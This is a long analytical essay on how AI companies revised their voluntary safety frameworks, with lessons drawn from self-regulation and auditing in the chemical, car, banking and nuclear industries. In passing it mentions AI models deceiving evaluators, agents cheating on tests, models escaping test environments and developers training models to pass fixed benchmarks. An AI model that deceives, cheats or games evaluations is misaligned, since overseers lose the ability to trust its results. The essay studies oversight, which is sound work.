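The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals on which Anthropic grades itself. It also adds Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and must sometimes submit to outside review. A promise to delay development now appears only in an appendix about competitors.

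In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation.
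- One company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. A report from the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Ambiguous test results don't by themselves justify dropping the pause, because the old policy already covered them. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Ambiguity made that rule harder to follow, but not impossible. The other two reasons concern what Anthropic could manage alone. The company foresaw that problem in 2023 and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it reached the higher levels.

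Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause in name only, by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It considered this but decided it would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Dropping a promise openly at least lets customers and critics see that it is gone.

The new goals have produced some work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of its target date. The goal was to match or beat everything participants in its bug bounty could find. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself.

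### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it was nearing its thresholds on automated AI research. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause, because the old policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

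At a higher threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to have, at minimum, security that could stop a government from stealing its model weights. Anthropic would cross this threshold if it observed or projected two years' worth of AI progress in one year, compared with the average pace between 2018 and 2024. It estimated that pace at about 35-fold a year in effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power. Two years' progress in one is therefore 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

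Anthropic's current policy keeps a similar threshold but changes what the company plans to do when it is reached. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Once it is met, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious research projects on security, record all critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, and test its models' behaviour more systematically. Security against the strongest attackers is now a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

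According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

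Less than nine months after rewriting its safety policy, Anthropic reached one of the new policy's thresholds. The old version of that threshold would have required Anthropic to have security against governments, while the new one requires it to research such security. The two versions are defined differently, so Anthropic's forecast may not have met the old definition, and an exception in the old policy might have applied. Still, the rewrite probably relaxed a requirement that would soon have applied.

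Anthropic had also redefined the threshold on 8 July, with the stated aim of capturing the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. Steady overall progress would no longer count, even if dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that time.

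The company changed the definition a week before such a close call, which looks suspicious. Four months later it declared that it had met the threshold, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to avoid doing so. But that is weaker evidence of its motives because, by November, the declaration didn't oblige the company to stop anything.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a living document. Under that version, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI promised not to release any model that presented more than a medium risk. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to release a model with high capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model with critical capability also needs safeguards during development.

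This change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's rating after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if the safeguards brought its rating down to medium. But the timing mattered, because OpenAI had warned that February that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, said the new structure made more sense and praised its coverage of models that misbehave inside the company. But the post objected that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, which lets OpenAI decide what "sufficiently" means.

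The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and it planned to rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. But OpenAI had been rating its models medium on persuasion, which wasn't high enough to block a release, so removing the category is only weak evidence that the company was trying to escape a restriction.

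Google moved in the opposite direction. It revised its 2024 framework in February 2025 and again that September, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The EU Code of Practice, which Google had signed, had listed the same danger two months earlier and may have prompted the addition. But Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google also dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

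OpenAI's rule on critical capability has since become relevant. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra. It gave the public prompt notice in this case, having reached that conclusion only the night before.

### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

All three companies have reserved some right to do less if their rivals do less. Google did so in its vague warning of February 2025. A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to cross one, without equivalent measures. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

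OpenAI's clause has more conditions. The company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But it must first confirm that this has happened, publicly admit the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Some clauses let a company relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker. The argument for them is that a safeguard achieves less if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model. But these clauses can also lower every company's safeguards, even if each tries to stay ahead of its rivals. Suppose two companies have safeguards that an impartial expert would rate 8 out of 10, and each may relax its own to half a point above the other's. Both could lower their safeguards if each underestimated the other's, though neither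 could if they knew the true ratings.

But a company knows its own safeguards far better than its rival's. Suppose each underrates the other by one point. Company A thinks B is at 7 and drops to 7.5. B thinks A is at 6.5 and drops to 7. A then drops to 6.5 and B to 6, and they can continue until few safeguards are left. If they only had to match each other, they would fall twice as fast. OpenAI's duty to confirm what a rival has done guards against this kind of error, but only if the rival reveals enough for OpenAI to check.

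A conditional promise can also lead companies to add safeguards. Suppose companies A and B can each adopt a safeguard that costs the adopter 10 and is worth 6 to each company. If both adopt it, each gains 2. If only one does, it loses 4 and the other gains 6. If A promises to adopt the safeguard whatever B does, B does better by not adopting it. But if A promises to adopt it only if B does, B gains 2 by adopting and nothing by refusing, so it adopts. The promise has to be visible and enforceable, because A could still gain by quietly dropping its safeguard while B kept its own.

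The effect of a condition therefore depends on what the company would do without it. A condition can make adoption possible for a company that would never have adopted the safeguard alone, but it only gives a way to drop the safeguard to a company that would have kept it anyway.

The current Anthropic policy uses conditions of the second sort. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two cases, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research:

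- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but the duty ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their overall safety.

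The usual situation is probably between these two cases, with several companies close together and at least one that has weak or secret safeguards. If five rivals prove that their models are safe and a sixth publishes nothing, Anthropic has no duty to delay. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. Companies could also wait for one another indefinitely, each wanting proof before it acts. A common start date and an outside body to check the proof would help.

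Anthropic takes a similar position on slowing development. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) reads the company's prospectus to mean that it would accept outside evaluators inside the company even if rivals did not, but would take other measures only if the whole industry did. Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) proposes legislation alongside voluntary steps. A law covering every developer would remove the need to guess what rivals will do. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

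### Learning or escape

People who see revision as learning can point to rules that nobody could have followed well. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute, but its researchers found they couldn't measure it reliably. Early rules also did some good before Anthropic replaced them. Anthropic credits the ASL-3 requirement with making it develop better classifiers, and some other companies have since adopted similar ones.

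Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports the opposite view, that Anthropic broke its commitments and that other companies' safety promises now deserve less trust too. One can hold this view without thinking Anthropic acted in bad faith. A promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing hard, and that is when Anthropic withdrew it.

The direction of the changes is some evidence of whether a company is learning, since a company that was learning should sometimes find its rules too weak. Anthropic's revisions since February 2026 have strengthened some rules and weakened others. It gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and began requiring itself to disclose every redaction. But it now promises fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all regular staff. Counting changes doesn't settle much, because losing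 the commitment to pause outweighs several small improvements.

A rule change just before a threshold can look like an attempt to avoid the rule, but companies also learn most about a threshold as they approach it. It would be more useful to know whether the old rule would have delayed a particular release. Outsiders don't know, for example, whether Anthropic could have protected Claude Opus 4 from sophisticated insiders in May 2025. If it couldn't, excluding them from its security rule may have allowed the launch to go ahead; otherwise, the exclusion made little difference.

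Under the 2025 policy, the company promised to publish each new version before it took effect, while the current policy also allows publication on the same day. A company could instead announce changes two months ahead and judge any model already in training by the old rules. Critics would then have time to object, and the company couldn't change its policy to allow an imminent release.

Outside reviewers can also report unwelcome findings. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's first Risk Report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. But that review covered only one risk assessment. To judge a rule change, reviewers would need to know which internal test results and security gaps the company knew about when it made the change.

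For a year after each revision, a company could also report what its old rules would have required of its new models. In November, for example, Anthropic could have disclosed whether its forecast also met the 2025 definition and how far its security fell short of the 2025 requirements.

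## What voluntary standards achieved in other industries

To find out whether a safety promise changed anything, researchers have to compare companies that made it with similar companies that didn't. Nobody has done this well for AI, because the promises are recent and most of the harms they address are hard to count. Researchers have done it for several older industries, where they had years of data on pollution, accidents or sales.

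### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In industry polls, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. At the end of the 1980s, the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It wanted to improve its members' safety and environmental record, and public opinion with it. Lenox notes that the association also said it wanted to avoid government intervention. By 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

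Responsible Care was a process standard, with ten principles and six codes that together contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing their waste, but each company decided how much and how. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

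The programme also required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the campaign group PIRG tested this by calling 192 facilities with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 2014). When PIRG repeated the test in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

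King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect on pollution because US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. The study covered about 1,500 companies and 3,606 facilities up to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate for a plant with the same number of employees, in the same branch of the industry and the same year, so that large plants would not look dirty just because of their size.

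In 1990 the programme's 130 members made up less than 9% of the companies but had about a third of the facilities. Companies that were large, well known or mostly made chemicals were more likely to belong, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Dirtier companies were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox's estimates imply that a company with an average chance of membership, about 9%, would have had a chance of about 12% if its emissions were one standard deviation higher for its size and branch, and about 20% if it worked in branches that were one standard deviation dirtier.

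Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, and so looked dirtier than they were.

Membership didn't speed up improvement. The whole industry cut its emissions faster from 1990 than in the three years before, but the rate of reduction rose less among members than among non-members. The table shows the change in the yearly rate, calculated from King and Lenox's results.

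| What they compared | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 11 percentage points faster | 2 points faster |
| Companies, allowing for fixed differences between them | 12 points faster | 1 point faster |
| Plants | 13 points faster | 6 points faster |
| Plants, allowing for fixed differences between them | 19 points faster | 11 points faster |

King and Lenox conclude from the company figures that members improved no faster than before. In the plant figures, which give more weight to companies with many plants, members' rate of improvement did increase, but by about half as much as non-members'.

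King and Lenox also tracked how companies changed relative to others in their branch. By this measure, members fell behind similar non-members by 0.045 a year, which over six years adds up to about a third of the standard deviation between companies (0.8). But the difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for fixed differences between companies, because that estimate relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore describe the evidence that members improved more slowly as weak, but they are more confident that members didn't improve faster.

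Over the same decade, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. The association could have truthfully announced a large reduction since the programme began, and anyone without figures for non-members might have credited Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing campaigners' and officials' attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates its effect. A simpler explanation for the fall is that Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which affected both groups.

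### A second look at pollution, and at accidents

The comparison could still be unfair to the programme if companies joined because they were finding it hard to reduce pollution, since they might have done even worse outside it. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by using factors that affected whether a company joined but had no other effect on the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, though nothing else about that plant had changed. The method assumes that what Dow learns from cleaning up in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana.

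This working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants emitted roughly a quarter more toxic air pollution per employee than other similar plants. Most of that gap came from which companies had joined, and after correcting for this, it shrank to 5%, with a plausible range from 2% less to 12% more. But when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published the study in 2013, they estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% and its pollution per employee by 15.1%.

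The published version covers 3,278 plants and uses a partly different set of factors to predict who joined. Either change could have moved the estimate. The choice between total pollution and pollution per employee can't explain the difference, since the published figures for the two are almost the same. The working paper's estimate also depended on the method. It rose to 11%, though it was still not statistically significant, when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between plants instead of each plant's pollution the year before. The exact percentages therefore deserve little trust, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution.

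Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers copy the programme, although nobody had yet tested whether it made plants safer. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction.

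That estimate depends heavily on the correction for who joined, because members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The researchers' model implies that members would have had 4.3 without the programme. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of only 0.66. The larger estimated reduction was only marginally significant, and the effect on fatal accidents wasn't significant. Li and colleagues used a similar method on the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies later caught up.

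PIRG's *Irresponsible Care* counted at least 25,188 accidents at member companies' facilities between 1990 and 2003 and found no decline. The count comes from reports of oil and chemical discharges made to a national centre, so it covers more than serious injuries. It also leaves out non-members, whose record may have been better or worse.

If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the reason is probably that companies gained more financially from preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, argue that a safer plant lowers its owner's liability and insurance costs, and that managers can improve safety a lot just by paying attention to it. Workers also have a reason to cooperate, since they don't want to be hurt. Reducing pollution often means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and the law didn't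 restrict some of the chemicals on the reporting list, so companies gained little by emitting less of them.

The industry's reputation also benefited. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry created its Responsible Care programme. King has also written that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by making the public less worried. King and Lenox had warned that this could happen. A trade association can protect a shared reputation by influencing public opinion without solving the underlying problem, whereas fishermen who protect a shared fishery have to leave fish in the sea.

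### When auditors check the management system

King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the chemical industry responded constructively to criticism after some initial resistance. The industry's association had introduced a form of peer review in 1996, but the reviewers didn't audit companies or look for breaches of the law. In 2002 it decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. They have to renew the certificate every three years.

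*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on pollution. The study followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in pollution at members' plants with the change at others. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) likewise found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

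The most likely reason is that auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the standard didn't specify what the goals should be, so a plant could pass with modest targets. Laws and regulations had also come to cover much of the programme. They covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to a 2013 draft of the pollution study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. Non-members had to do most of these things too, so there was less left for certification to improve.

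King was more optimistic, writing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But he relied on a 2005 paper, which came out two years before the deadline for the first audits.

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has involved outside certification from the start. Vidovic and colleagues review studies of its effect, which have conflicting results. The earliest were favourable but relied on questionnaires. One surveyed only certified companies, so it had no comparison group. In others, the managers who described the results had probably helped decide to get certified, and may not have wanted to call it a waste of money.

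The better studies used emissions data. In 2005, Potoski and Prakash analysed more than 3,000 US facilities and found that certified ones reduced their pollution more than others. Michael Toffel reached the same conclusion in 2006 with a different method. But King, Lenox and Ann Terlaak found no link between certification and lower emissions in 2005, though they did find that certification was a sign that a company was working on its management system. In 2009, Michael Russo found lower emissions among early adopters.

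One possible explanation is that companies' reasons for getting certified changed. The first adopters may have wanted a better system. Later, large customers, including Ford and General Motors, began to require the certificate from their suppliers. A supplier that needs a certificate to keep a contract has reason to get it as cheaply as possible. If so, companies that had improved a great deal and companies that had hardly changed could pass the same audit. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, could have the same problem.

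### Pledges already under way

Researchers also disagree about whether the 33/50 programme worked. In it, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. Li and colleagues list several studies that found it effective and several that didn't. Its effect is hard to judge partly because the agency launched the programme in 1991 but measured reductions from 1988, so three years of progress counted towards the goal before any company had agreed to it.

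In 2011, the government launched England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, which let companies choose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work, such as printing calories on menus or removing artificial trans fats from their products. Major British supermarkets had already promised in 2007 to remove these fats from their own brands, so the trans fat pledge required little of them.

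Evaluators at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine read the companies' plans and progress reports and judged whether each action had probably started before the company signed the deal. For the alcohol pledges, they concluded that roughly two-thirds of the actions were already happening and that only about a tenth were likely to have come from the deal. The evaluators relied on documents that the companies wrote themselves, often with little detail. But a company that had started something new because of the deal would have wanted to say so, so the evaluators are unlikely to have missed much.

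Drinks companies also promised to take a billion units of alcohol out of the market by the end of 2015, about 2% of sales, mostly by making drinks weaker. The government soon announced that they had passed the target. But British alcohol consumption had been falling since about 2004, and researchers at the University of Sheffield objected that the calculation didn't properly separate the companies' efforts from changes that would have happened anyway.

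The UK's sugar policies allow a rough comparison between a voluntary target and a tax. In 2016 the government announced a levy on sugary soft drinks, which companies could avoid by using less sugar. It also asked companies to cut the sugar in other foods, such as biscuits, cereals and chocolate, by 20% by 2020, with no penalty for missing the target. Between 2015 and 2019, average sugar content fell by about 44% in drinks covered by the levy and by about 3% in foods covered by the voluntary programme.

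The comparison exaggerates the levy's advantage, because manufacturers can replace sugar with sweetener much more easily in a drink than in a chocolate bar. Still, the voluntary programme reached less than a sixth of its target, and the government knew which foods the programme covered when it set that target.

### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The European Commission, which had been considering a law, agreed to hold off as long as the industry kept to its plan. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009.

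This commitment was more demanding than most voluntary standards because it set a numerical target, a deadline and an official test. It had some early success. Average emissions from new cars fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 163 in 2004, helped by a shift from petrol to diesel. But the industry needed to cut 3.5 grams a year and managed only about 2.6. In 2007 the Commission announced that it would legislate, and in 2008 the average was still about 154 grams.

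ACEA's promise applied to the industry's average, and ACEA hadn't published a target for each company. If a maker of heavy, powerful cars did nothing, the average got slightly worse, but nobody could accuse that company of breaking its word. A maker of small cars that did more than its share would have helped its competitors meet the shared target.

The 2009 law that replaced the promise gave each manufacturer its own limit, adjusted for the weight of its cars. Together, the limits came to an average of 130 grams by 2015. A manufacturer that exceeded its limit had to pay a fine for every car it sold, rising to €95 for each extra gram. The industry reached 130 grams two years early, and by 2015 the average was about 120. Emissions fell by almost 5 grams a year under the law, compared with about 2.5 grams a year under the promise.

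Much of this improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with drivers' actual fuel consumption. It found that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. The official average fell 29% between those years, from about 170 grams to 120. Adjusted for this difference, it fell only 8%, from about 185 grams to 170. Companies had learned to prepare cars for the test, for example by taping over gaps in the bodywork and using special tyres.

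The fines therefore made companies take the laboratory result seriously, but it was a poor measure of what regulators cared about. Europe responded by introducing a more realistic laboratory test from 2017 and adding road tests for some other pollutants. An AI developer that faced a fine for failing a fixed safety benchmark would have the same incentive to train its model for the test.

### The banks that left

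Members of a voluntary scheme can also leave it. The United Nations convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks, and it grew to more than 140, with about $74 trillion in assets. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for the most polluting industries.

Joining the Net-Zero Banking Alliance was popular while investors and governments were pressing banks to act on climate change. In the United States, that began to change in October 2022, when 19 state attorneys general, nearly all Republican, demanded documents from six large banks about their membership. All six stayed for another two years. Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan then left between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration in January 2025.

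The largest Canadian banks followed, then several Japanese ones. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to align their business with a warming limit of 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer, and in October the members voted to end the alliance as a membership organisation. Its guidance is still available to any bank.

The departures may have changed less than they seem to, because membership hadn't clearly changed what banks did. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez compared lenders with and without net-zero commitments. They found that the committed lenders didn't cut lending to the polluting sectors they had targeted any more than the others did, and didn't finance more renewable energy. Many of the banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets.

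The sequence also shows how members affect one another. While nearly every large bank belonged, a bank that left would have attracted attention. Once six had left, the remaining American and Canadian members stood out instead, and staying exposed them to political attack. The reputational pressure that had led banks to join then contributed to their leaving.

### Inspectors, insurers and a regulator

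American nuclear operators built a much stronger scheme. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The companies feared, with reason, that another accident anywhere could close all their plants.

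The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other operators, who can recognize a badly run control room. They watch people work, interview them and grade the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but the companies' chief executives hear them at a private annual meeting, so the head of a poorly run plant has to face other executives whose businesses it puts at risk. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can make a plant's insurance more expensive.

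The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO's work with its own inspectors at the plants and the power to shut them down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely and judged it highly successful, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

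Reactors ran more reliably afterwards. In 1980 American nuclear plants produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and in 2000 about 88%. This measures safety only indirectly, since a plant that rarely breaks down might still fail in an emergency. INPO also wasn't solely responsible for the improvement, because the commission tightened its rules after the accident too. And the system has missed serious problems. Neither INPO nor the commission noticed that acid was eating through the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. By the time workers discovered the damage in 2002, the acid had gone through the thick steel and left only a thin inner lining.

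INPO also benefited from weak competition among its members. Most of them in the 1980s were utilities with their own territories and regulated prices, so they hardly competed. An engineer could tell another company how to prevent a pump failure without putting their own employer at a disadvantage. King and Lenox list this weak competition, along with the small number of companies and the regulator, among the differences between INPO and Responsible Care. With so many differences, we can't tell from one successful case which mattered most.

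### What AI companies share with these industries

Frontier AI companies are few and share a reputation, the same two conditions that led chemical companies and nuclear operators to organise. The hacking incidents of 2026 led to calls to slow all frontier AI development, and a serious accident at one developer could bring strict rules for all of them, as nuclear operators feared would happen in their own industry.

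AI developers compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. A developer that explains to a rival how it stopped its models from escaping a test environment may help that rival release its next product sooner. The Joint Commitment relies on outside auditors and doesn't let signatories inspect one another, so it looks more like Responsible Care after 2005 than like INPO.

If the comparison holds, the accord should work best against harms that cost the developer money or embarrass it, as accidents did in the chemical industry, and less well against harms that are hard to trace to one developer. This prediction rests only on an analogy, but outsiders can test it once companies report on their new controls, by checking which kind of risk received more money and staff.

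AI also lacks a common measure of models' misconduct. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law made both groups report the same chemicals in the same units, starting before the programme existed. Outside tests of AI models, such as Gray Swan's measurements of how often agents cheat, are a start, but they cover a few dozen situations and began after the main commitments.

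Even with good data, researchers might not be able to settle the question, because almost all the leading developers have signed at least one voluntary commitment. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is typical of concentrated industries. When nearly every company adopts a programme at the same time, researchers have no similar outsiders to compare them with. They could still compare companies' behaviour before and after signing, or study commitments that only some companies made, such as the safety chapter of the EU Code, which Meta refused to sign.

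The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is that AI lacks a regulator with inspectors. No American agency stations staff at AI developers or can shut down a model as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over general-purpose models but much less experience using those powers. Without such a regulator, an AI version of INPO could not report a dangerous developer to anyone able to make it stop. It could expel the company, but expulsion may not be a deterrent, since some members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance cared little about being outside the group.

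## Outside auditors and government testing

The six signatories of the Joint Commitment have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but their audits could differ greatly. A developer that hires its own auditor can influence which auditor is chosen, what it may examine, what standard it applies, who reads its findings, and who has to act on them.

### How a developer sets the terms

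When developers let outsiders examine non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The developer can often influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are made public.

A developer's choice of evaluators limits what an assessment can find. If the developer invites specialists in biological weapons but nobody who is good at detecting deception by the model, their report could be accurate and still miss the model's most serious fault.

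What outside evaluators can learn depends on their access. An evaluator with an ordinary customer's account may see the model refuse every dangerous request, but can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is hiding it. Finding out requires a version without the filter. To check a claim about security or training, the evaluator also needs internal records and interviews with staff. Evaluators need enough time as well. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in April 2025, and warned that its tests were limited.

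Auditors who get better access can have less freedom to publish. In August 2025 OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's written reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

The developer can also choose an easy standard. If an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer with weak rules can pass. Responsible Care certification had a similar problem.

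An outside evaluator can usually only advise. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even inside the company. Anthropic was not obliged to publish this advice or act on it, but it included the advice in the model's system card and released a later version that it believed it had fixed.

Checks that developers invite can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers have found problems that developers then fixed before release. It is harder to know how many of these problems the developers' own staff would have caught.

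### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the most polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

Under the system's rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant hired its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

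Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
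- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To measure auditors' honesty under the old system, the engineers also repeated some readings at the other plants. Auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

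| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

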